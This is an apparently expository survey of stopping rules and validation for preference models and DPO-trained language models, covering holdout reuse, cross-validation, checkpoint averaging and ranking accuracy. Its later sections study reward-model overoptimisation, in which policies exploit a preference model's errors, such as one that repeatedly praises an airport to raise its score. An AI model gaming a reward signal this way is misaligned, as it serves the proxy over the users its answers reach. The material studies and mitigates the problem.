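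Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, ran a more realistic version. They generated random labels for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features. The simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

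### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out set. The developer chooses a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget, and can see the training set but not the held-out one. The program then works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The developer submits something to measure, such as the accuracy of a new model. If the budget is zero, the program refuses to answer.
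3. Otherwise, the program computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set, and compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the gap is no larger, the program returns the training average.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average with noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

When results on the training and held-out sets agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out pairs. When they disagree, the noise limits how much any single pair can influence the answer, which is the idea behind differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately may grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of those questions involve overfitting. In the random-label experiment,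 Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

Thresholdout works poorly for preference models when applied directly. After the first epoch, a model's training accuracy is often well above its held-out accuracy, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from the training set. A developer could instead take it from an ordinary validation set and use Thresholdout to protect a second held-out set. The budget would then fall mainly when overuse had made the validation results misleading.

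The guarantee also needs far more data than most developers have. The theorem's formula requires about 5.5 million held-out pairs to keep 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and the method worked in their experiment with 10,000 examples. But a four-point threshold would hide the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The method is better for checking whether a long series of improvements is real than for choosing when to stop.

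### Why reuse has often done little harm

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions. Contestants could see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, but their scores on a hidden part determined the winner. Contestants who overfitted to the visible part should have scored lower on the hidden part. Where there were signs of overfitting, the effect was typically below one percentage point.

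Similarity between models helps to explain the result. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Chance affects the scores of similar models in mostly the same way, so comparing many of them gives less room for overfitting. Preference models fine-tuned from the same language model should also benefit.

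The size of the test set matters more. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, there is a 95% probability that about 257,000 models chosen in advance would all score within one point of their true accuracy, even by a calculation that ignores how similar the models are. With 1,000 preference pairs, a single model with 72% true accuracy would score more than a point too high or too low nearly half the time. One of the Kaggle exceptions based its visible scores on only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. A preference set with many pairs but few prompts or labellers carries a similar risk.

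Preference pairs are also easier to overfit through repeated testing because they have only two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that overfitting by a given amount takes more tests when there are more classes. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained about three points from 5,000 tests. With the same number of tests, the voting trick would gain about ten points on 50,000 two-way choices with random labels.

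So the reassuring results apply only partly here. Comparing a few dozen similar models on 10,000 varied pairs carries little risk. With a few hundred pairs, or after months of adjusting the training data in response to results on the same validation set, a one-point gain is weak evidence that a model has improved. Even an error that was harmless on Kaggle could be larger than the difference between two checkpoints.

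### A separate test set

A test set removes the bias from the reported score, but it does not improve the choice of checkpoint, and its pairs cannot be used for training or validation. With very little data, the test score is also of limited use, because the standard error on 113 test pairs is over four points, more than the 2.9-point excess that the test set would remove.

The developer can instead estimate the excess and subtract it, which takes no extra pairs. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) develops tools for this, including one for judging when the excess is large enough to matter. Subtracting the excess expected if all the checkpoints were equally good corrects too much when one of them really is better.

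A test set becomes a validation set once its result influences a decision, such as when a disappointing score leads the developer to change the learning rate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends preparing several test sets for a series of comparisons and using each as a validation set after its round. A team that collects preference data continuously can do this easily by setting aside part of every new batch.

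Using an extra held-out set to make the final choice can worsen results on new data. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which this happened because the extra set left less data for tuning.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation holds out several parts of the data, or folds, in turn and averages the results, so it is less noisy than one small validation set. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis of small datasets, five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of tuning past the best choice by about a quarter compared with a single 20% validation set, and repeating it five times with new divisions reduced them by 38%. Having ten times as much data reduced them by 47%.

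The average score of the winning configuration is still too high, because the developer chose it for that score. Nested cross-validation corrects this with two loops. The outer loop sets aside one fold at a time. The developer makes every choice by cross-validation on the remaining data, then scores the result on the outer fold. With ten outer and five inner folds, this takes 50 training runs per configuration, plus ten to retrain the winners. The harm-recovery preference model takes 20 to 30 minutes a run, so one configuration would need 20 to 30 hours. Few developers would consider nested cross-validation for a model with 70 billion parameters.

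Nested cross-validation fails if the developer makes any choice before dividing the data. When Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings on all the data before cross-validating, the estimated error was too low on all 13 of their benchmarks, by up to 1.2 points. The method also fails if pairs from one prompt or user end up in different folds. It estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of stopping time, not of the particular model the developer will use.

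### The one-standard-error rule

A developer can choose the earliest checkpoint whose validation result is within one standard error of the best. The data can't clearly distinguish this checkpoint from the best one, and it has had less time to memorise labels and inflate its margins. The rule needs no extra data or training.

The rule loses accuracy whenever the model was still improving. Suppose the true accuracy rises by half a point per evaluation up to the tenth, and the measured values are exact. On 113 pairs, the standard error of a single result is 4.3 points, so the rule picks the second checkpoint and loses four points. The standard error of the difference between the two checkpoints is a better choice. It is 2.7 points, so the rule picks the fifth checkpoint and loses 2.5 points. With the same method on 1,000 pairs, the loss is only half a point.

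The rule makes most sense when the validation curve is flat and the developer has other reasons to prefer less training, such as better calibration. It works less well if the learning rate falls during the run, because the earlier checkpoint misses the small final steps. In a sweep, "earliest" has no clear meaning, so the developer has to decide beforehand which settings count as more cautious.

Evidence on a related method supports using such caution selectively. Schneider and colleagues describe a 1997 proposal by Ng that sometimes selects a model ranked slightly below the one with the lowest validation error. This worked better than always choosing the lowest-error model when the data was noisy, but could be too conservative when there was less noise.

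### Retraining on all the data

Retraining on the training and validation pairs combined, as Prechelt recommends, requires another full run and leaves no validation set to check it. It is most worthwhile when data are scarce and the validation set took a large share. Returning 5% of the pairs to training is unlikely to improve the model enough to justify the risk of training without that check.

"The same length of training" also becomes ambiguous when the training set grows, because it can mean the same number of steps or the same number of epochs. If the best harm-recovery checkpoint had come after two epochs on 1,017 pairs, at a batch size of eight, that would be 256 steps. On all 1,130 pairs, 256 steps cover only 1.8 epochs. Since repeated pairs seem to cause much of the overfitting, it is usually safer to keep the number of epochs the same and stretch the learning-rate schedule to match.

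Retraining reproduces the length of the chosen run but not the chance effects in it. If a checkpoint was best because of the order of the training data, the new run may peak at a different point. The method works best when the stopping time is averaged over several runs, and worst when it comes from a sharp peak in a single run.

### Averaging checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several, parameter by parameter, into a single model. *QAM* (2026) traces this method, for checkpoints from one run, to a 2018 paper by Izmailov and colleagues. In the simplest preference model, where training changes only the final linear layer, the averaged model's margins are exactly the average of the checkpoints' margins. In a full network this holds only approximately, and only if the checkpoints' weights are close together.

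Averaging checkpoints reduces the random movement caused by the latest batches. In the single-pair example with fresh labels and a step size of 1, averaging six checkpoints far enough apart for their deviations to be independent reduces the margin's standard deviation from about 0.7 to about 0.3. Lowering the learning rate during training has a similar effect, so averaging could help most when the rate stayed high.

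Averaging late checkpoints has had mixed results in recent language-model training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of a base model, taken 25 steps apart, with more weight on the later ones. The average consistently outperformed each of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains in German, and because of a trade-off, its developers did not consider the method a decisive source of capability.

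*Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) tests checkpoint averaging in a closer case, a policy trained directly on preference pairs, and gives more weight to checkpoints with lower loss. The best average beat the final checkpoint by about 1% on a combination of tests for toxicity and truthfulness. But that average was chosen from many recipes using the same tests, so the gain probably includes some of the selection bias that averaging is meant to avoid.

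These experiments used language models that write text, not preference models that score it, so a developer should compare the average with the final checkpoint on validation pairs. This takes one extra evaluation and no training. Averaging does not remove errors that all six checkpoints share, such as memorised wrong labels or a learned preference for long answers. The developer still needs held-out pairs to check that the window ends before overfitting sets in. The window's length should be fixed in advance, because trying 20 windows and keeping the best would bring back the selection problem.

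## Stopping when the language model is trained directly on preferences

Many developers skip the preference model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A DPO run has its own log loss, margin and held-out accuracy, so developers can apply the same stopping rules as for a preference model. These rules can stop training too late, because a DPO model has to write good answers as well as score them, and its held-out loss can keep falling after its answers have started to get worse.

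### The policy as its own preference model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, set out the derivation. Under the best policy for reinforcement learning, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under a reference model (usually the starting model) times e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty, called λ earlier. DPO uses this relation in reverse. Write π for the policy's probability of an answer and π_ref for the reference model's. Solving for the score gives

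score = β log(π / π_ref) + a constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the implicit margin:

β × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

The DPO loss is −log σ(implicit margin), the same log loss that trains a preference model. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

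A hypothetical preference pair shows how little this loss requires. In this example, an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and β is 0.1.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −100 |
| Log-probability after training | −122 | −112 |
| Implicit score | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The implicit margin has risen to 1.0 and the loss has fallen to 0.313, but the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. The probability of the preferred answer has fallen by a factor of seven, and the loss fell only because the probability of the rejected answer fell by a larger factor.

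*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, and corresponds to a preference model's accuracy. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher raw probability. The invented pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues concentrate on ranking accuracy because users get answers sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

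Ranking accuracy is biased against long answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. A long preferred answer therefore tends to rank below a short rejected one, whatever their quality. On HH test pairs, the untuned language model Pythia 2.8B has a ranking accuracy of 46.4%, or 51.0% after a correction for length. DPO doesn't seem to help much. Zephyr, a public 7-billion-parameter model, scored 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after it, though its developers may not have trained it on HH data.

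### Few rankings change before the validation loss turns

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH comparisons, using three random seeds for each model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs but Llama for only one, because computing power was limited. For most seeds of the two smaller models, validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch, which fits the practice of training preference models for one epoch.

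The researchers then tracked 1,000 training pairs through one of the Pythia runs. When the validation loss reached its minimum, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. The implicit margin had grown steadily until then, except on pairs where the policy had lost a correct ranking. Most of the growth was on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

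These models typically start out misranking a little over half the pairs in HH data. If that was true here, the corrections raised ranking accuracy by at most about five percentage points, measured on pairs the model had trained on.

A short theorem explains why corrections are rare. Let *c* be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected answer:

c = log π_ref(rejected) − log π_ref(preferred)

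The implicit margin can then be rewritten as

β × [log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) + c]

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the difference between the two log-probabilities is at least zero, which happens exactly when the margin is at least β*c*. A higher margin means a lower loss, so the ranking is correct if and only if

loss ≤ log(1 + e^(−βc))

With β at 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

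| Reference model's bias towards the rejected answer (*c*) | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |

Real values of *c* can be much larger. In one HH pair, a user thanks the assistant for advice on choosing a VPN service. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further tips, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Under Pythia's reference model, *c* is 457.6, so with β at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10^(−20). At the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over the three seeds, above its starting value of 0.693.

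Even a perfectly trained policy can leave such a pair uncorrected. If 73% of people prefer an answer, the right margin is 1, and with β at 0.1 the policy would still misrank the pair whenever *c* exceeded 10. Chen and colleagues allow for this by calculating the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. On a dataset with several votes per pair, the median calculated accuracy was 93% to 99% for four public models, whose actual accuracy was 40% to 42%.

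That gap is probably too large. When all four raters agreed, the researchers took the true preference rate to be roughly 99.9%, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9. Four matching votes are also quite likely if the true rate is 90%, which would make the margin only 2.2. The calculation also needs β, which was unknown for some of the models, so the researchers tried values from 0.01 to 10. Even so, a developer can learn very little from a held-out ranking accuracy near 50% about whether a DPO run has gone on long enough.

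### Win rate can fall while test loss is still falling

A more direct test of a policy is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. Chen and colleagues took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B from a single epoch of DPO and measured their win rate against the reference model on 500 answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Training and test loss were both still falling at that point.

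In a second experiment, the researchers varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying *c* in the loss by a factor γ, where γ = 1 is ordinary DPO and γ = 0 ignores the reference model. They trained nine versions of Pythia, with γ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when γ was 1.25 or more, and they again diverged in models whose weights had changed a lot. Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquired in pre-training.

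This evidence is limited in some respects, since it comes from one fairly small model and one automated judge, and a win rate measured on 500 answers has a standard error of about two points. But the pattern is a problem for any stopping rule based on validation loss, because even a patience of one won't end the run if the loss is still falling when the answers begin to deteriorate. A rule based on held-out ranking accuracy would stop later still. Reward accuracy might do better, but it uses the same fixed answers, which don't show what the policy now writes.

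Refitting the scale of the margins also helps less here than it does with a preference model. In DPO, the inflated margins are already part of the policy's probabilities, so rescaling the implicit scores afterwards doesn't change the policy's answers.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found a similar mismatch in newer models. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with β at 0.1, and used Llama 3 70B to judge each epoch's checkpoint against the starting model on 805 prompts. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped markedly. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was a worse policy than the best one available, and higher evaluation losses were associated with better win rates.

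The researchers used only one seed and were arguing for a rival method, which splits the pairs into two to four parts and trains a DPO policy on each. It combines the policies by taking the lowest probability any of them gives each possible next token, then rescaling these probabilities to total 1. With enough parts, the win rate levelled off instead of falling. However, the researchers compared this method with two others using each method's best epoch on the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of them does when the developer has to choose a stopping point without knowing which epoch scores best.

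In one study, Pythia's win rate began to fall within one epoch, while in the other, the newer models improved for several. Barla and colleagues used LoRA, as Singhal and colleagues appear to have done for the preference models that tolerated five epochs. LoRA may explain the difference, but the datasets and models also differ. Either way, a fixed number of epochs is unlikely to suit every DPO run.

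Figures from Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor the quality of a policy's answers during training, although they reject early stopping partly because they say nobody can. Generating and judging answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours to train it for an epoch, so a developer could test every saved checkpoint and keep the best. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the developer would still need more prompts to separate close results, and fresh prompts for a final test of the winning checkpoint.

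### An optimum nobody wants

Part of the problem is the DPO loss itself, which depends on two answers per prompt and doesn't measure how likely the policy is to write anything else.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple case in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. As with a preference model, when each pair has one uncontradicted label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. The loss approaches its minimum when the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the preferred answers' do not. The preferred answers need not be likely, so a policy can get arbitrarily close to the minimum while putting nearly all its probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data.

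Suppose the reference model gives a probability of one third each to a preferred answer, a rejected answer and some nonsense, with β at 0.1. A sensible policy might write the preferred answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.56. Another policy has a loss of 0.0004, even though it writes the preferred answer one time in a million, the rejected one with probability 10^(−40), and nonsense the rest of the time.

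A larger β doesn't remove this optimum. It is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but Fisch and colleagues point out that with finite data of this kind it only slows the policy's approach to the optimum. Real language models share parameters between answers, which may help or hurt. Still, the assumptions Fisch and colleagues make are plausible, since most datasets have one label per pair and the policy has billions of parameters.

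Fisch and colleagues show that training can move toward a bad optimum, which the optimum's existence alone doesn't guarantee. They study a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of an answer independently from the same distribution. They prove that gradient descent on a single pair never raises a certain upper bound on the preferred answer's probability, and usually lowers that bound. The probability moves to answers that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

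A small example makes the mechanism visible. The model knows five words, starts with equal probabilities and always writes four words. The preferred answer is "the capital is Paris" and the rejected one is "the capital is Lyon". The three shared words cancel in the margin, so training raises the weight of "Paris" by some amount *s*, lowers that of "Lyon" by the same amount, and leaves the rest alone. With β at 0.1:

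| *s* | DPO loss | Probability of the preferred answer | Probability of "Paris Paris Paris Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.63 | 0.632 | 0.22% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.00003% | 92% |

The probability of the preferred answer is highest at *s* = 0.63, when the loss has barely changed. In the last row the margin is only 1, which is correct if 73% of people would choose Paris, so the policy is not overconfident, but it is still useless. Results on a held-out set of similar pairs would improve steadily throughout.

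Stopping at *s* = 0.63 would prevent most of the damage here, but the best stopping time differs from pair to pair. If two four-word answers have no words in common and the vocabulary contains only their eight words, the preferred answer's probability rises throughout training, from 0.02% towards 0.4%, so stopping early leaves that pair underfitted. Fisch and colleagues describe early stopping as a trade-off between degenerate results on pairs with similar answers and underfitting on pairs with distinct ones. A language model that reads context will not collapse as crudely as a bag of words, but preferred answers have also lost probability during DPO in several other studies.

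Fisch and colleagues propose bringing back the preference model instead. They train one on the pairs, then train the policy until its implicit margins match the preference model's margins. Those targets are finite, so matching them doesn't require pushing any probability to zero. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the best version beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The gain was larger on summaries when the researchers had skewed the training pairs towards short answers. When to stop still matters, because an overtrained preference model would pass on inflated margins as targets.

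### Dataset size as the stopping time in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of open language models with DPO for one epoch, and tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Training on fewer pairs for one epoch is a form of early stopping. Tuning this way takes more compute than saving checkpoints from one long run, but each run can complete its own learning-rate schedule.

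Most of the pairs followed a recipe from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). A strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. No human judged the individual pairs. Held-out accuracy on such pairs would probably be a poor stopping signal, because it measures how well the policy separates a strong model's answers from a weak one's, and the policy may do this easily long before it has finished improving.

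The Olmo team instead measured performance on a range of tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to fall. No stopping point was best for every task, so the team chose the setting that did best across its development tests.

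These declines occurred within a single pass over the data, as in the Pythia run, so repeated pairs probably didn't cause them. The more likely explanation in both cases is that fitting the comparisons better had stopped improving the answers. A validation set of more such comparisons isn't designed to detect this.

The peak at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs applies to one kind of data, and the dataset's composition mattered at least as much as its size. The team started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts. It tested each subject's effect by combining 50,000 of these prompts with 50,000 from that subject, then compared nine hand-made mixtures, which beat uniform sampling. The effects were hard to predict; adding more programming prompts, for instance, lowered scores on programming tests.

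Changing the source of the comparisons also had large effects. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter development model, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

| DPO data | Average | Mathematics (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| The previous Olmo dataset | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newly judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
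| The same, with worse rejected answers | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Strong-model and weak-model pairs | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-judged and strong–weak pairs combined | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Training on the strong–weak pairs alone raised the mathematics score by nearly 14 points but lowered the instruction-following score by almost five, so a developer who watched only one of these tests would misjudge the run. The final dataset for the non-reasoning Olmo model combined both sources and is listed at about 260,000 prompts, well above the earlier peak. A developer therefore shouldn't apply a limit found on one mixture to another without a new sweep.

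Benchmarks can also miss problems such as wordiness. The preferred answers tended to be longer, by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and policies trained on such data become wordy. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some tests, especially in mathematics, but staff who tried the models informally almost always preferred the more concise model. The team chose the final DPO checkpoint using these informal trials, test scores and answer length.

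For the non-reasoning model, the team also waited until after reinforcement learning to choose between two DPO checkpoints. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better in the informal trials. Runs that started from the more concise policies improved more steadily and ended with better results. The team suggests that, with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, a policy that uses fewer tokens per answer has more room to improve.

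## Whether better held-out accuracy produces a better policy

A preference model with higher held-out accuracy does not always produce a better policy, though developers want high accuracy because they expect it to. One reason is that training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the held-out pairs. Similarly, a DPO policy's win rate can fall while its ranking accuracy is still rising.

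### What optimisation does to a preference model's errors

Suppose a preference model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when a policy's answers gain in score, the share of the gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

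If the preference model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of every gain in its score is a real gain in quality, and the model is 75% accurate on random pairs with noiseless labels. If the variance of the errors is only a third of the variance in quality, accuracy rises to 83% and three quarters of every gain is real. Under these assumptions, a more accurate preference model always gives a better policy, and no amount of optimisation makes the policy worse.

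Real policies do get worse, so some of the errors must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, a learned preference for longer answers may be right within that range but wrong beyond it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single preference model named the right one, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub and a popular destination.

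Held-out accuracy can be misleading even before a policy drifts that far. In 2022 Anthropic found that its preference models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. As a policy improves, more of the comparisons that matter are between two good answers, so average accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs overstates how well the preference model can guide the policy.

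In one hand-written pair of answers about how US presidential elections work, Anthropic's preference models strongly preferred a fluent explanation with subtle errors to an answer that admitted to not knowing. All the answers they were trained on had come from language models, so text that people had written to mislead was probably unlike their training data.

### Gold models

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" preference model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a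 policy against each small model and tracked the policy's gold score.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling takes the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which averages log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy writes. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score changes as follows:

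best-of-*n*: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000.

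Larger preference models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before quality fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same data gave exactly the same gold score as training for one, whereas one epoch on four times as much data gave a substantially higher score. These labels contained no noise, so the models had no wrong labels to memorise. Extra epochs could do more harm with human labels, some of which are wrong.

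Gao and colleagues also tested the assumption behind held-out monitoring almost directly. They hypothesised that two preference models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on plenty. They found what they call weak evidence for this in the gold scores from best-of-1,000 sampling.

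Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of data quantity more precisely. They trained preference models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one epoch on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they found the *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest score from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. This peak score rose in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak score by about 11% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. For the smallest preference model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The same pattern appeared when noise had changed a third of the labels.

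Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many normally distributed rewards. The best of *N* draws lies roughly √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average, and *M* comparisons can carry information about at most 2*M* answers. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes log(*pM*), the data can't support much further improvement. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset, so a developer can't calculate a stopping point this way, but the formula does give the rate at which the stopping point should move. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-*n* sampling means about ten times as many samples. The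 experiments tested the height of the peak and not this rule about where it falls.

### When validation loss fails to predict robustness

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with public models and found a case where validation loss did not predict over-optimisation. They trained five preference models with 44 million parameters each, for five epochs, on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. They then used each model to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The model with the highest validation loss showed no over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

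The losses differed only slightly, and a pattern like this across five models can easily be chance, so it isn't a reason to prefer a higher loss. But a developer who trains models from several seeds and keeps the one with the lowest loss may well keep one that a policy can exploit.

Coste and colleagues use all five instead. They give each answer the lowest of its five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Either method eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-*n* sampling. When the team flipped 25% of the labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average for single models. With PPO, the ensembles also needed a small penalty for drift, but a single model needed one 20 times larger, which considerably reduced quality.

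### Moderately accurate models that trained better policies

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim that the most accurate preference models are not the best ones to train on. Their experiment is relevant to early stopping because it compares preference models at different points in training. Each preference model judged the relevance, factuality or completeness of long answers to questions, and the researchers used these models to train three small T5 language models with PPO. The relevance models were trained for 2 to 2,852 steps and were 49% to 69% accurate. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a moderately accurate preference model.

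I don't think this evidence is strong enough to justify stopping before held-out accuracy peaks. Three other preference models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, judged the final policies. The most accurate models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%. A judge that is about as accurate as the model under test can't reliably tell a better policy from one that the judge's own errors favor.

Selection alone could also produce the paradox. If 20 preference models were all equally good to train on, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in 20. The researchers suggest that moderately accurate models give more varied rewards, which encourages the policy to explore. But on factuality, the model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate model.

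### Accuracy as a predictor of human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the other side in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, where they had people judge policies to test Preference Proxy Evaluations, their benchmark for preference models. They sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. Nine public preference models each picked a preferred and a rejected answer to every prompt, and the team used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each model's picks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and a few untuned models.

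Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any other measure the team tried on that data. Measures of how well a preference model ranks whole language models, such as Spearman's rank correlation, had almost no predictive value. For example, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that on hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but was right on only 56.6% of individual pairs. The policy trained on its picks did no better than untuned Llama.

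Accuracy on a preference model's worst categories of prompts was an even better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. If so, a developer should track validation accuracy on the weakest category as well as the average.

Nine models is a small sample, though. The published figures for hard prompts give a correlation of about 0.71 between accuracy and the final rating, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The policies also differed little, since people would prefer the best of the nine to the worst only about 56% of the time. The design also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the preference models scored only the starting model's answers, so the policy could not drift towards unfamiliar answers that received high scores.

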